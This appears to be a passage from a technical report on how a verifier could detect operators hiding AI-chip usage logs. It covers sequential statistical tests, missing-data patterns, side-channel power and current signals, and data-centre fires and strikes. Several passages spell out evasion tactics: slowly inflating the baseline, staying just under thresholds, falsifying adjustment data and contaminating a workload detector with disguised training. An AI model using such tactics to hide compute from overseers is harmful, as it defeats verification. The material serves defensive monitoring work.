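A short baseline can cause false alarms even when nobody is cheating. In the 2000s the English health service set each hospital trust targets for infections with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, based on that trust's infection count in a single year. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe one trust that had 37 cases the year before the baseline year and, by luck, only 23 in the baseline year. It then had 40, 41 and 38, and failed its target three years running without getting noticeably worse. They recommend averaging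 over several periods, or shrinking the baseline towards the average as above.

Choosing which history to show can be enough to distort the test. The expert in the de Berk case assumed that the number of incidents on her ward was abnormally high, although according to Gill and colleagues there had been even more two years earlier. The hospital's director had not told the investigators about those incidents because the ward had a different name then. If a data centre changes its name, owner or asset register, its earlier records could be left out in the same way.

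An operator can manipulate a self-updating baseline slowly. Suppose the verifier compares each quarter with the one before, and the operator hides enough logs to raise the count of missing logs by 5% each time. The first increase is 10 logs, which doesn't stand out because the difference between two independent counts of about 200 has a standard deviation of 20. After 12 quarters, the operator is reporting 359 missing logs a quarter and has hidden about 940 in total. If the verifier had compared each count with the original 200 instead, the count would have passed the threshold of 246 in the fifth quarter.

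Adjusting for the mix of chips makes the test much more powerful when the operator is honest, but a dishonest operator can falsify the data behind the adjustment. Hospital death statistics have a similar weakness. Patients recorded as receiving palliative care are more likely to die, so recording more of them raises the number of deaths a statistical model expects. According to HSJ, a British journal for health managers, Professor Jarman told a public inquiry that three trusts had changed this coding so dramatically that they would have had to become "terminal care hospitals overnight". He said the effect was to remove deaths from the comparison. A hospital guide ranked Mid Staffordshire, a trust with doubtful coding, ninth safest in England in the same year that the regulator found it in urgent need of improvement. *Patient coding and the ratings game* (Hawkes, 2010) notes that the trust's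 recorded death rate after a broken hip was a fifth of the national average. A chip operator could similarly raise the expected number of failures by labelling healthy boards as early production, or a cool hall as a hot one.

The SHMI doesn't adjust for palliative care because trusts record it so differently, according to *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026), which publishes the palliative care figures alongside the SHMI instead. A verifier could follow the same rule and adjust only for what it can check, such as the model and the manufacturing date tied to a serial number. Some variation with innocent causes would then stay in the standard deviation and reduce the test's power, but the operator couldn't fake the data used for the adjustment.

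The verifier should also fix the baseline before it sees the count and draw it mainly from other operators. If several of those operators are concealing losses, their data will raise the expected number and widen the spread, making the concealment harder to detect. Spiegelhalter and colleagues limit this effect by resetting the extreme values, for example the top and bottom 10%, to the cutoff values before they estimate the spread. A jump in reported failures may also come from better detection rather than manipulation. Kokolis and colleagues saw the apparent failure rate rise when engineers added new health checks, because the checks exposed failures that had probably been happening already. Running the old and new checks side by side for a quarter would show how much of a jump is due to better detection.

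### Small losses over many quarters

An operator who knows that the threshold is 246 will stay below it. If it hides 30 logs a quarter, its count of missing logs averages 230, and each quarter's test has only a 14% chance of catching it. Over three years it would hide 360 logs. Sequential tests are designed for this case and add up evidence from one quarter to the next.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running score. The verifier first converts each quarter's count into $z_t$, the number of standard deviations above the baseline, and chooses $\delta$, the size of excess it most wants to catch. Then

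$$S_t = \max\{0,\ S_{t-1} + \delta(z_t - \delta/2)\}, \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

The score rises when the count is more than $\delta/2$ standard deviations above its expected value and otherwise falls, but never below zero. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a system for hospitals with $\delta = 2$, and mention default thresholds of 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm. If failures are independent, 230 missing logs each quarter give $z = 2.12$ and add 2.24 to the score, so the operator would trigger an alert in the second quarter and an alarm in the third. If the failure rate varies by 30%, the same count gives $z = 0.49$, which would subtract about 1 each quarter, so the score stays at zero. Accumulating evidence makes up for a noisy baseline only if the verifier looks for a smaller excess and waits much longer.

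Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses the likelihood ratio directly. Each quarter the verifier multiplies the ratio so far by that of the new count. It stops and finds an excess if the ratio exceeds $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, stops and clears the operator if it falls below $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise waits for another quarter. Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $\beta$ the probability of missing real concealment. To compare an average of 230 with one of 200, a count of $x$ adds

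$$x\ln\frac{230}{200} - 30$$

to the logarithm of the ratio. With $\alpha$ at 0.1% and $\beta$ at 10%, the limits are 6.8 and −2.3. A steady 230 adds 2.1 a quarter and crosses the upper limit in the fourth. A steady 200 subtracts 2.0 and clears the operator in the second.

An operator may start cheating after the test has cleared it, so the verifier has to restart the test. Without a lower limit, an honest first year would push the ratio far down, and the operator could later hide many logs before the ratio rose enough to raise an alarm. The CUSUM prevents this by not letting its running total fall below zero.

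The verifier must also decide what to compare an operator's count with. A CUSUM against the operator's own history detects changes, but misses an operator that has been concealing losses since the first day. A CUSUM against other operators can catch that operator, but can also flag an honest one whose count is high because of a bad building. Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied both types to stroke deaths at Mid Staffordshire, and both gave an alert in the tenth quarter of the data and an alarm in the twelfth. The trust repeatedly blamed its high death figures on coding difficulties, until an investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess mortality.

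Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, a few at a time. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied Wald's test to the deaths of his older patients, and the analysis for the public inquiry found that a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test could have exposed him earlier. But when researchers tried the method on other doctors, adjusting only crudely for differences between their patients, many also set off the alarm for blameless reasons, such as looking after elderly people in care homes.

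A test that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm against every honest operator, so a single false-alarm rate doesn't describe it well. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* instead reports the number of false alarms that begin per hour of monitoring and the share of time spent in alarm. The CUSUM above, with its alarm level at 5, would flag an honest operator roughly once in 700 quarters if the counts fit the test's assumptions exactly.

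### Many operators and many tests

If each honest operator triggers a false alarm once in 700 quarters on average, a verifier watching 100 of them will get one about every seven quarters. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the single-quarter test produces an average of four false alarms a year across 100 honest operators, and the chance of a year without any is 2%. At 0.1%, the chance of at least one in a year is still one in three. If the verifier tests ten halls at each operator separately, false alarms become ten times as frequent on average.

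The crude remedy is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of flagging any honest operator low, but greatly reduces the chance of detecting concealment. An alternative is to control the *false discovery rate*, the share of alarms that are false. Suppose that one of 100 operators is concealing 64 logs and that failures are independent. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, each quarter produces on average one false alarm and one true one, so about half of all alarms are false. With a rate of 0.1%, about a tenth are false. Spiegelhalter and colleagues, who monitored about 200,000 series of hospital deaths, found that keeping the false discovery rate below 10% generally led to a threshold near 1 in 1,000, so they adopted that as a fixed threshold.

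Even so, the regulator contacted the hospital about only 42 of the 85 mortality alerts in the year to July 2008, after checking the rest for faults in the data or the adjustment. It also inspected some trusts at random, as well as those that looked riskiest, and a verifier could usefully do the same. In 2006, inspectors rejected 26% of the declarations of compliance they checked in the high-risk group and 13% of those in the random group. The screening was therefore better than chance but missed a good deal, which nobody would have known without the random visits.

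Separate tests can also lead to the opposite mistake, which is overstating the evidence when combining their results. The 1 in 342 million in the de Berk case came from multiplying the probabilities for three wards. With enough wards, multiplying makes anyone look guilty. If ten halls had average losses, each with a probability of one half, the product would be about 1 in 1,000. Fisher's method corrects for this by comparing $-2\sum \ln p_i$ with a chi-squared distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are tests. For the ten average halls, it gives 84%. For de Berk, according to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), it would have given 1 in 1,000 even with the expert's data and assumptions.

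### What to do with an alarm

The 1 in 36,000 calculated above is the probability that an honest operator would have so many missing logs, not the probability that the operator is honest. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, warns at length against confusing the two, because courts and experts keep doing so. To calculate the probability of concealment, the verifier needs the likelihood ratio and the prior odds. If failures are independent, a count of 260 is about 4,200 times more probable when the operator has hidden 60 logs than when it has hidden none. If one operator in 100 conceals logs, the probability of concealment is then 98%. If the failure rate varies by 30%, the ratio is only 1.9 and the probability is 2%.

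The same quantities give the threshold. If $C_F$ is the cost of a false accusation and $C_M$ the cost of missing real concealment, the verifier should act when

$$\text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds} > \frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

In the independent case, with the same prior odds and both errors treated as equally bad, the threshold is about 246. It falls to about 238 if a miss is ten times as bad as a false accusation, and rises to about 255 if a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss. These shifts are small compared with the gap between 246 and 445, which depends on how much the failure rate varies. Negotiating over how to weigh the two errors could therefore move the threshold less than a modest error in the baseline would.

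The evidence needed for an alarm also depends on what follows it. An honest operator can answer a request for maintenance records in a few days, so the verifier can make one on weak evidence. A formal accusation between states needs far more evidence. The verifier can therefore use two thresholds, like the alert and alarm levels of the hospital system, with the lower one for requests and the higher one for accusations.

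These calculations weigh concealment against only one alternative, chance variation around the baseline. Ruling out chance does not rule out other causes of an excess. In 1988 an American court tried Jane Bolding, a nurse, for murdering patients after 57 cardiac arrests on her shifts, when no other nurse had more than five in a comparable period. An epidemiologist testified that the odds against chance were 100 trillion to one. The judge acquitted her because the figures showed at most that she was present. Green and colleagues also describe a cluster of deaths on a neonatal ward in England that raised suspicions of misconduct, until a statistician worked out the date on which the death rate had risen and a doctor recognised it as the day the ward had changed its supplier of milk formula.

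*Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) advises treating a high figure as a "smoke alarm" and adds that an ordinary figure does not prove good care either. For the operator with 260 missing logs, a defective batch of boards would produce the same 60 extra losses as a hidden training run, so no refinement of the count can distinguish them.

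## Testing whether the missing logs fall where there was something to hide

An operator that is expected to lose about 200 logs a quarter and reports 200 missing will pass any count test, even if all 200 come from chips that worked on the same undeclared job. So the verifier also has to check which logs are missing and when they disappeared.

### Gaps that depend on what the record contained

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a gap depends on. For each chip, let $M=1$ if its log is missing, let $Y$ be what the log would have shown, and let $X$ be what the verifier knows about the chip without the log, such as its model, age and hall.

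- *Missing completely at random*: every log has the same chance of being lost, so $P(M=1\mid X,Y)=P(M=1)$.
- *Missing at random*: the chance depends only on what the verifier knows, so $P(M=1\mid X,Y)=P(M=1\mid X)$.
- *Missing not at random*: the chance depends on $Y$ even among chips with the same $X$.

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because it covers losses concentrated in one hot hall. Such losses count as missing at random if the verifier knows which hall each chip was in and chips in the same hall lose their logs equally often, whatever work they did.

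Concealment makes logs go missing in a non-random pattern, but ordinary hardware wear can too. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) describes instability in GPU servers as a particular problem under sustained heavy load. If training strains chips more than other work does, training logs will go missing more often even if nobody is hiding anything.

A verifier cannot tell from the surviving logs alone whether the losses depended on what the logs recorded. Suppose a data hall has 1,000 chips and 900 readable logs, of which 90 show training. If the losses had nothing to do with content, about 10 of the 100 missing logs would also have shown training. If the operator destroyed logs to hide an undeclared run, all 100 might have shown it. The 900 surviving logs are the same in both cases. The verifier therefore needs outside information about the missing 100, or a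 way to observe, for every chip, whether the operator had a reason to hide its log. Researchers in two other fields have worked with this kind of evidence.

### Fishing vessels that stop transmitting

Many ships carry a transponder, part of the automatic identification system (AIS), that broadcasts their position to prevent collisions. A gap in the broadcasts can mean that the crew switched off the transponder or that no satellite picked up the signal. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to tell the two causes apart using 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019.

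They first discarded gaps that probably had technical causes. They excluded waters within 50 nautical miles of shore, where signals interfere, and areas where satellites normally receive ten or fewer positions a day from each vessel. They also excluded gaps shorter than 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies. They counted a remaining gap as deliberate only if the vessel's signal had been coming through well, with at least 14 positions received in the 12 hours before the gap.

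This left 55,368 suspected switch-offs, which hid between 3.2% and 6% of fishing vessels' time at sea in the study area. On a test set of known cases, 86% of the gaps the rule flagged were deliberate. Judging by its overall accuracy score, the rule caught slightly less than half of the deliberate gaps, because it was chosen to keep false positives low.

Next, they compared places where vessels switched off with places where vessels fished and kept transmitting. The presence of loitering refrigerated cargo ships was the best predictor of switching off, with 49% of the relative importance among the model's eight factors. These ships can take a catch from a fishing vessel at sea and so help to launder illegal fish. Switch-offs also peaked at around 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive fishing waters end.

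Other motives for going silent were lawful. Tuna vessels switched off their transponders where pirates were active. Trawlers near Alaska were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors, since American authorities could still track them through a separate system. Another vessel went silent, but a transponder on its fishing gear kept broadcasting and revealed a transfer to a cargo ship, which both ships had permission to make. A gap that coincides with a motive for hiding therefore does not prove a violation.

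Most gaps in vessel tracking are also technical, even though cheating is common in the fishing industry. A later paper, *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific*, attributes only 11% to 16% of unseen fishing activity to crews deliberately switching off their trackers.

### Pollution monitors that shut down on bad days

American states run the air monitors used to determine whether their own counties meet federal limits, and a monitor is typically allowed to miss up to a quarter of its required readings. In September 2013, a politically motivated closure of lanes to the George Washington Bridge caused a huge traffic jam. A monitor in nearby Jersey City was out of service for 13 days around that time. The federal Environmental Protection Agency attributed the outage to an equipment malfunction.

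Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether this monitor tended to stop when the air was about to get worse. To measure motive, they used public pollution alerts, which local governments issue when their own forecasts predict bad air. For each of 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, they compared the week centred on the alert with the period 11 to 30 days away from it. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of days, but this share was 10.1 percentage points lower in alert weeks and 28.6 points lower on the alert day and the day before.

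To estimate how often chance would produce such a drop, they moved the 21 alerts to random dates, recalculated the difference, and repeated this 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of the shuffles gave a difference at least as extreme as the real one.

They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors and flagged 11.7% of them, or about 159, at a threshold where chance alone would flag about 68. That is strong evidence that some monitors were shutting down selectively, but over 40% of the flagged monitors could be false alarms. Monitors were more likely to be flagged in counties already violating federal limits, where the incentive to hide pollution was greatest.

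Federal officials suggested that local agencies were taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for the coming pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that any such maintenance made the monitors miss the peaks. They also found that weather data could not predict the gaps, which is evidence against bad weather causing both the alerts and the breakdowns. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* published their study in May 2026.

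Both studies first account for the gaps that technical causes would produce, then test whether the remaining gaps match a motive that can be measured independently. For AI chips, the technical causes are the ones used for the baseline: chip model, age, batch and hall. Signs of motive include undeclared work, notice of an inspection, and whether the chip belongs to a group that could have trained an AI model together. The verifier should choose which of these signs to test before seeing which logs are missing, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find one that fits by chance.

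### Signals that a "dead" chip was working

If the operator says a chip is dead, any work done on that chip contradicts the claim, so the verifier doesn't have to tell training from other work, which is usually the hard part.

| Signal | What would contradict the reported failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Current into the chip | A working chip's current after the reported date | Someone must install the sensor beforehand |
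| Power and cooling of a hall | More power or heat than the remaining chips could produce | A few chips make little difference to the total |
| Network traffic | Data going to or from the chip | The most complete taps require redesigned hardware |
| Job schedule | Jobs assigned to the chip after it failed | The operator keeps the schedule |
| On-chip counters | Later readings of temperature or use | The operator's software can forge them |
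| Repair tickets | No ticket, or one written long after the failure | The operator can write a ticket at any time |

Current is the most direct of these signals. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. From the current alone, they could distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work, including idling, with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* used a detector built only from recordings of idling and inference. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of recorded windows containing training, even when the operator disguised the training in one of five ways. However, an operator could defeat this check by training a model while the verifier was recording examples of permitted work. In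 one test, adding 18 windows of training to 340 of permitted work reduced detection of one disguise to zero. To check a chip reported as dead, the verifier would not need examples of permitted work, since the chip should do nothing.

Power readings taken further from the chip are less informative. During training, chips draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange results, in a cycle of roughly a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, in simulations, a meter on the whole facility taking two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. Such a meter could reveal training in a building that the operator had reported as shut down, but could not identify the chips involved.

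Total energy use is even weaker evidence. Using measurements on A100s, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, in the worst case, a power reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. Part of this uncertainty arises because the operator can attribute the energy to declared work. The operator cannot do this for a supposedly dead chip if the meter covers only that chip.

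Counters on the chip are easier to read. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) lists nine that software can read every second on any Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation without slowing it down. But an operator could forge these readings or replay old ones, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out. Independence from the operator matters for outside sensors too. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) found that reported particle pollution in China fell by 6% after monitoring firms won contracts from the local governments they were monitoring, but satellite measurements did not change.

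A sudden end to the readings is weak evidence of concealment, since genuine failures often come without warning. The operator's other records are more useful. At the German computing centre that Bidollahkhani and colleagues studied, the job scheduler recorded when a health check took a faulty server out of service. A genuine failure should leave similar records, but they may be incomplete. The researchers had obtained complete matching telemetry for only 15 of 69 GPU incidents. A verifier that treated every incomplete file as suspicious would therefore suspect most genuine failures.

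### A worked permutation test

Suppose 60 of an operator's 260 missing logs come from one hall, which holds 2,000 of the operator's 100,000 chips. If losses were spread evenly, the hall would have about $260 \times 0.02 = 5.2$. A permutation test shows how unusual 60 is. The verifier assigns the 260 losses to chips at random, counts how many land in the hall, and repeats this, say, 10,000 times. The highest count would be about 16.

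Here the verifier can also calculate the exact probability:

$$P(K\ge 60)=\sum_{k=60}^{260}\frac{\binom{2000}{k}\binom{98000}{260-k}}{\binom{100000}{260}}\approx 6\times 10^{-45}.$$

If the verifier chose this hall because it had the most losses, the verifier should compare 60 with the highest hall count in each shuffle. With 50 halls of equal size, that raises the probability at most fiftyfold, which makes no practical difference.

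But this test treats every chip as failing independently, and one broken cooling system can ruin many chips at once. To allow for that, the verifier can shuffle whole halls instead. Suppose that before it saw any losses, it had marked one of the 50 halls as suspicious because the power readings there looked like undeclared training. If each hall has its own faults, unrelated to what its chips were doing, the marked hall has a 2% chance of having the most missing logs. If it does have the most, that is modest evidence that the losses are concentrated where there was something to hide. The tiny probability above doesn't measure this, because it only rules out a chance scattering of individual failures.

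The same reasoning applies to timing. Suppose that 20 of the hall's 60 logs vanish in the seven days after the verifier announces an inspection. A 90-day quarter contains 84 possible seven-day windows, so the probability of a coincidence cannot be lower than 1 in 84, however striking the pattern. If all 20 logs vanished on one day in the middle of the quarter, seven of the 84 windows would include that day, and the probability would be 1 in 12. If this happened after four announcements, the probability of coincidence all four times would be about 1 in 20,000.

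Reports can jump at such times for an innocent reason. Staff preparing for a visit may search the storerooms and find chips that died months ago, so the verifier should date each loss by the last independent sign that the chip was working, not by the date of the report. An operator with advance notice may also pause its hidden run and lose no logs. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to study a similar setting, where pollution monitors ran on a known schedule of one day in six, and found significantly worse air on the days when they were off.

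### Telling a fault from a motive

Suppose the operator blames a bad batch of chips for the 60 losses. The hall lost 3% of its logs in the quarter, about 15 times the 0.2% lost elsewhere. The batch explains the cluster if other operators also lost 3% of their logs from the same batch, but not if they lost 0.2%. Batches do differ. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) reports that GPUs installed in the Titan supercomputer before 2016 had many more recorded failures than later ones, although the older GPUs had also had longer to fail.

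Genuine failures can also cluster by rack, as *Anomaly Detection in High Performance Computers* (2019) found on Taurus, another supercomputer. If the operator blames cooling, temperature records should support that explanation. *Spatiotemporal Modeling of Node Temperatures in Supercomputers* (2015) used such records to trace the cause of an "overheating epidemic" in a machine called Mustang.

The most useful comparisons are those where hardware failure and concealment would remove different logs. Chips in a hidden training run probably share fast network links. A cooling fault affects chips along the same flow of air or water, and a bad batch affects chips with similar serial numbers. These groups often overlap, because chips in one rack tend to share network links, cooling and manufacturing batch, but sometimes they differ.

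Suppose the hall has four cooling zones of 500 chips each, and a network group of 500 chips spread evenly across them. If cooling failed in one zone, about a quarter of the 60 lost logs, or 15, would come from the network group, whereas nearly all 60 would if the operator was hiding a run on that group. To make the loss of the whole group's logs look like a cooling failure, the operator would have to lose the logs of all 2,000 chips in the hall, four times as many as it wanted to hide.

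## Fires, floods and power failures that destroy many logs at once

The tests described so far rely on many separate losses. A fire that burns a hall of 2,000 chips is a single event, so counting the losses won't show whether the operator started it. The verifier needs to establish what caused the fire and, even if it was an accident, whether it destroyed the chips and records that the operator lists as lost.

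### What recent disasters destroyed

The most fully documented public case is the fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025. Workers were moving lithium batteries and had switched off only one of eight battery racks when sparks flew between them, according to the state audit described by 김 (2026) in *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공*. The fire gutted a server room and paralysed 709 government systems. Staff had left G-Drive, a file store for civil servants, out of the backups because its data was large and unstructured, so its contents are permanently lost. Jennings-Trace (2025) reported in *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* that the fire destroyed over 850 terabytes that had no backup. Of the affected systems, 237 kept the original data and the backup in the same server room. Only 54 had a disaster-recovery system, and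 engineers used seven of those to recover.

Auditors blamed the Daejeon fire on negligence and illegal subcontracting, though much of what happened there would look like concealment to a suspicious verifier. Sixteen months before the fire, the centre turned away fire-safety inspectors because its server rooms were a "security area", so they never saw the room that later burned. During the fire, staff asked firefighters to hold off on using water to protect the equipment, and nobody used any for three hours. Operators with nothing to hide also refuse inspections and skip backups, so either is only modest evidence of concealment.

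The March 2021 fire at OVHcloud, a French cloud company, also started in backup power equipment. It destroyed one of the four data-centre buildings at the company's Strasbourg site and part of a second. OVHcloud later restarted the surviving buildings. Many customers without backups lost their data, and at least one customer who had paid for backups lost those too, because OVHcloud kept them in the same building as the originals. In April 2023, cooling water leaked into a battery room at a Paris data centre that housed part of Google's cloud, and a fire followed. That accident mainly interrupted service, with one of the three zones in Google's Paris region out for about two weeks. Google advised customers to switch to other regions.

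A fire at a Delhi data centre in June 2026 affected its customers very differently. ServerNews' *Пожар из-за литиевых АКБ в индийском ЦОД STT GDC нанёс масштабный ущерб* (2026) attributes the fire to lithium batteries. Cobrapost's *Tata Delhi Data Centre Fire Causes "Extensive Damage", Google Ops Hit* (2026) reports "extensive damage" to parts of the site and difficulty recovering data. One company feared it had lost more than 20 years of business data, according to The Irish Times' *Even the cloud cannot solve everything* (2026). Google's cloud services slowed but kept running because Google sent traffic through other sites, according to The Pioneer's *Google Cloud services hit by disruptions after fire at Delhi data centre* (2026).

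War has done more damage than any of these fires. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near an AWS data centre in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Water from fire suppression added to the damage. A second group of data centres in Bahrain failed in April. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). By then, most customers were running again elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). In Russia, a drone hit a data centre in Vladimir owned by the internet company Yandex, the third strike on one of its sites (DCD, *Third strike on Yandex data center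 in Russia*).

A missile or drone strike is easier to confirm than an electrical fault, because outsiders can see it and the attacker may claim it, as Iran's Revolutionary Guards did. The damage is harder to check while fighting keeps inspectors away. AWS took six months to declare the data lost. It first mentioned drones nearly 36 hours after reporting trouble, and answered no questions outside its status page, according to The Stack. A verifier should treat a delay like that as weak evidence of concealment.

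### How often an honest operator loses a hall

Public figures are too poor to give a reliable rate of serious fires per site per year. The Energy Incident Register, a public list, recorded eight data-centre fires and power failures worldwide in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 by mid-October 2026, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026). These totals combine fires with power failures and omit incidents that never became public. The rise may also reflect better reporting or more data centres.

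Industry surveys don't give a reliable rate of fires per site either. After the Strasbourg fire, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, wrote that its members had reported 11 fires among about 8,000 incidents since 1994, all of them contained with little damage. But members report voluntarily, and the figures don't include the number of sites.

We can still estimate a rough range by assuming a round figure of 10,000 data centres worldwide. Twenty incidents a year is then one per 500 site-years. That rate is probably too high for the loss of a hall, because many of the incidents would have destroyed nothing. Counting only the fires in Strasbourg, Daejeon and Delhi gives three in six years, or one per 20,000 site-years. That is surely too low, because it leaves out fires that attracted less attention.

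An operator with 20 sites would therefore lose a hall to fire once in 25 to 1,000 years. A verifier watching 100 such operators would see between four genuine cases a year and one a decade. It should plan for such a case and not treat the first one as proof of cheating. A second fire at the same operator within five years would be more surprising. If fires were independent, the probability that a given operator would have two in that time would be about 2% at the high rate and 1 in 80,000 at the low rate. But they might not be independent, since an operator often buys the same batteries for all its buildings. None of these figures applies in a war, when one attack can hit several sites.

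The rate may also change as owners deal with the batteries. South Korea has been moving them out of the server rooms at Daejeon, according to 한's *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도* (2026). But another data centre caught fire in Seoul on 29 September 2026, and ServerNews' *В Южной Корее опять загорелся ЦОД и опять из-за систем электропитания* (2026) reports that power systems were again to blame. On 3 December a South Korean government committee approved mandatory safety procedures for installing, replacing and moving major data-centre equipment, according to Telecompaper's *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire* (2026). Any records these procedures leave of who worked on which equipment, and when, would help a verifier after a fire.

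### Power failures and water

A power failure by itself rarely destroys a log. Permanent storage keeps its contents without electricity, so the log should be readable when the power returns, except perhaps for an entry the chip was writing when the power failed. A surge can do damage, but the chips can still be examined afterward, so an operator who blames a power failure for 2,000 missing logs should be able to produce the chips they came from.

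Floods often have the same effect as power failures, because generators and fuel pumps tend to be in the basement. When Hurricane Sandy flooded lower Manhattan in 2012, several data centres lost their backup power while the servers upstairs stayed dry. Water that reaches the servers can short-circuit and corrode them, but it leaves the chips in place, and a laboratory may be able to read their memory. A later section covers whether memory can also be read after a fire.

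### How investigators find the cause

Fire investigators first look for where the fire began, and then for what ignited there. They compare burn patterns with witness accounts and with what they know about how fire spreads. Burn patterns alone can be misleading. In a 2005 exercise in Las Vegas, 53 investigators examined two burned test rooms, and for each room only three identified the quarter where the fire began.

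Data centres offer better evidence of a fire's cause than most buildings because many instruments monitor them. The order in which smoke detectors and circuit breakers tripped can show how the fire spread, and battery systems record temperatures and voltages. At Strasbourg, firefighters' thermal cameras showed two backup power units burning, and a supplier had serviced one of them the previous day. After the Daejeon fire, a forensic team examined the batteries in a water tank. Instrument records can burn if they are stored in the building, so a verifier should ask the alarm company, the electricity supplier and the fire service for their own records.

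Investigators traditionally class a fire's cause as accidental, natural, deliberate or undetermined. They need evidence of a specific fault to call a fire accidental, and evidence that someone set it to call it deliberate. NFPA 921, the standard American guide, says they should not call a fire arson just because they have ruled out every accident they can think of. Undetermined findings are common. French investigators of the Strasbourg fire, for example, suspected moisture in a power unit but could not be certain.

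An undetermined finding should therefore change the verifier's estimate very little. If, to use invented numbers, investigators fail to find the cause of 40% of accidental fires and 60% of staged ones, the likelihood ratio in favor of staging is only 1.5. Even a finding of arson doesn't prove that the operator was hiding something, because a stranger or a disgruntled employee may have set the fire. A finding of accident doesn't completely clear the operator either, because it doesn't show which chips were in the room.

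### Counting burned accelerators

A building fire burns the resin out of circuit boards and melts aluminium and solder, but it usually leaves steel, copper and silicon. Server cases often stay in their racks, and the processors inside remain recognisable. An H100 has one large processor die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, and a B200 has two, so inspectors have to know the model to work out the number of accelerators from the number of dies. If the floors have collapsed, inspectors have to sift the debris and can only estimate the number.

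Inspectors need not open every server. Suppose the operator reports 2,000 burned chips in 250 servers, and that 25 of the servers actually held none. If inspectors open 30 servers chosen at random, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one without chips:

$$1-\frac{\binom{225}{30}}{\binom{250}{30}} \approx 0.97.$$

The inspectors must reach the site before anyone clears it. Owners want to rebuild, and salvage companies want the metal, so an agreement on usage logs would need to require the operator to seal the site until the inspectors finish their count. The insurer may also have sent its own assessor, and the verifier can compare the assessor's list of destroyed equipment with the one it received.

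Counting the remains shows how many accelerators burned, but not which ones. Printed labels rarely survive, and a damaged chip's electronic serial number may be unreadable. The verifier therefore depends on records made before the fire, such as inspections, deliveries and the hall's power readings. If the hall drew only enough power for 1,200 busy chips in its last week, it may still have held 2,000, some of them idle, but the operator should be able to explain the difference.

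### What off-site copies change

Most of these difficulties matter much less if a copy of each log is stored elsewhere. Shavit's rule requires a chip to wait for the remote server to acknowledge each hash, so a fire cannot erase any hash already sent. The 4,030-chip run in the earlier example would log about 403 snapshots a day, or one every three to four minutes, so the verifier's record of it would continue almost until the fire.

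Backup copies of the logs must be stored far from the originals. A copy in the same room would have burned at Daejeon, a copy in the same building burned at Strasbourg, and in Bahrain the damage spread across several zones that AWS had designed to back each other up. After the first strikes, AWS told customers to recover from remote backups in other regions, ideally in Europe, according to 404 Media. The verifier should also test the copies by restoring a few, because Daejeon's recovery systems turned out to be of little use.

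The shards also need distant copies, because the hashes are of little use without them, but shards take up far more space than hashes. A fleet of 100,000 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory and one snapshot every ten days, would produce up to 800 terabytes of shards a day. That is nearly as much as Daejeon lost in total, and staff gave G-Drive's size as one reason for not backing it up.

Sampling would make the volume manageable. As the hashes arrive, the verifier could pick one in 100 at random and require the operator to copy the matching shards to a distant site immediately. The copies would total at most 8 terabytes a day for the whole fleet, and would still include about four shards a day from the hidden run. To protect its trade secrets, the operator could keep the copies at its own site, since the verifier's hashes would expose any alteration. The operator would also have to copy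 the training transcripts, because a shard is hard to interpret without one.

A disaster can erase all the logs recorded since the last copy. For a run that lasts a year, copying daily puts the records of 0.3% of the work at risk, copying weekly 2% and copying quarterly 25%. These shares are larger for faster runs. A building with 20,000 chips could do the same work in about 74 days, so the whole run could fall between two quarterly copies. With weekly copies, the verifier would lose the records of at most about a tenth of it. The permitted time between copies should therefore depend on how quickly the largest building could finish a forbidden run, not on what is convenient for backups.

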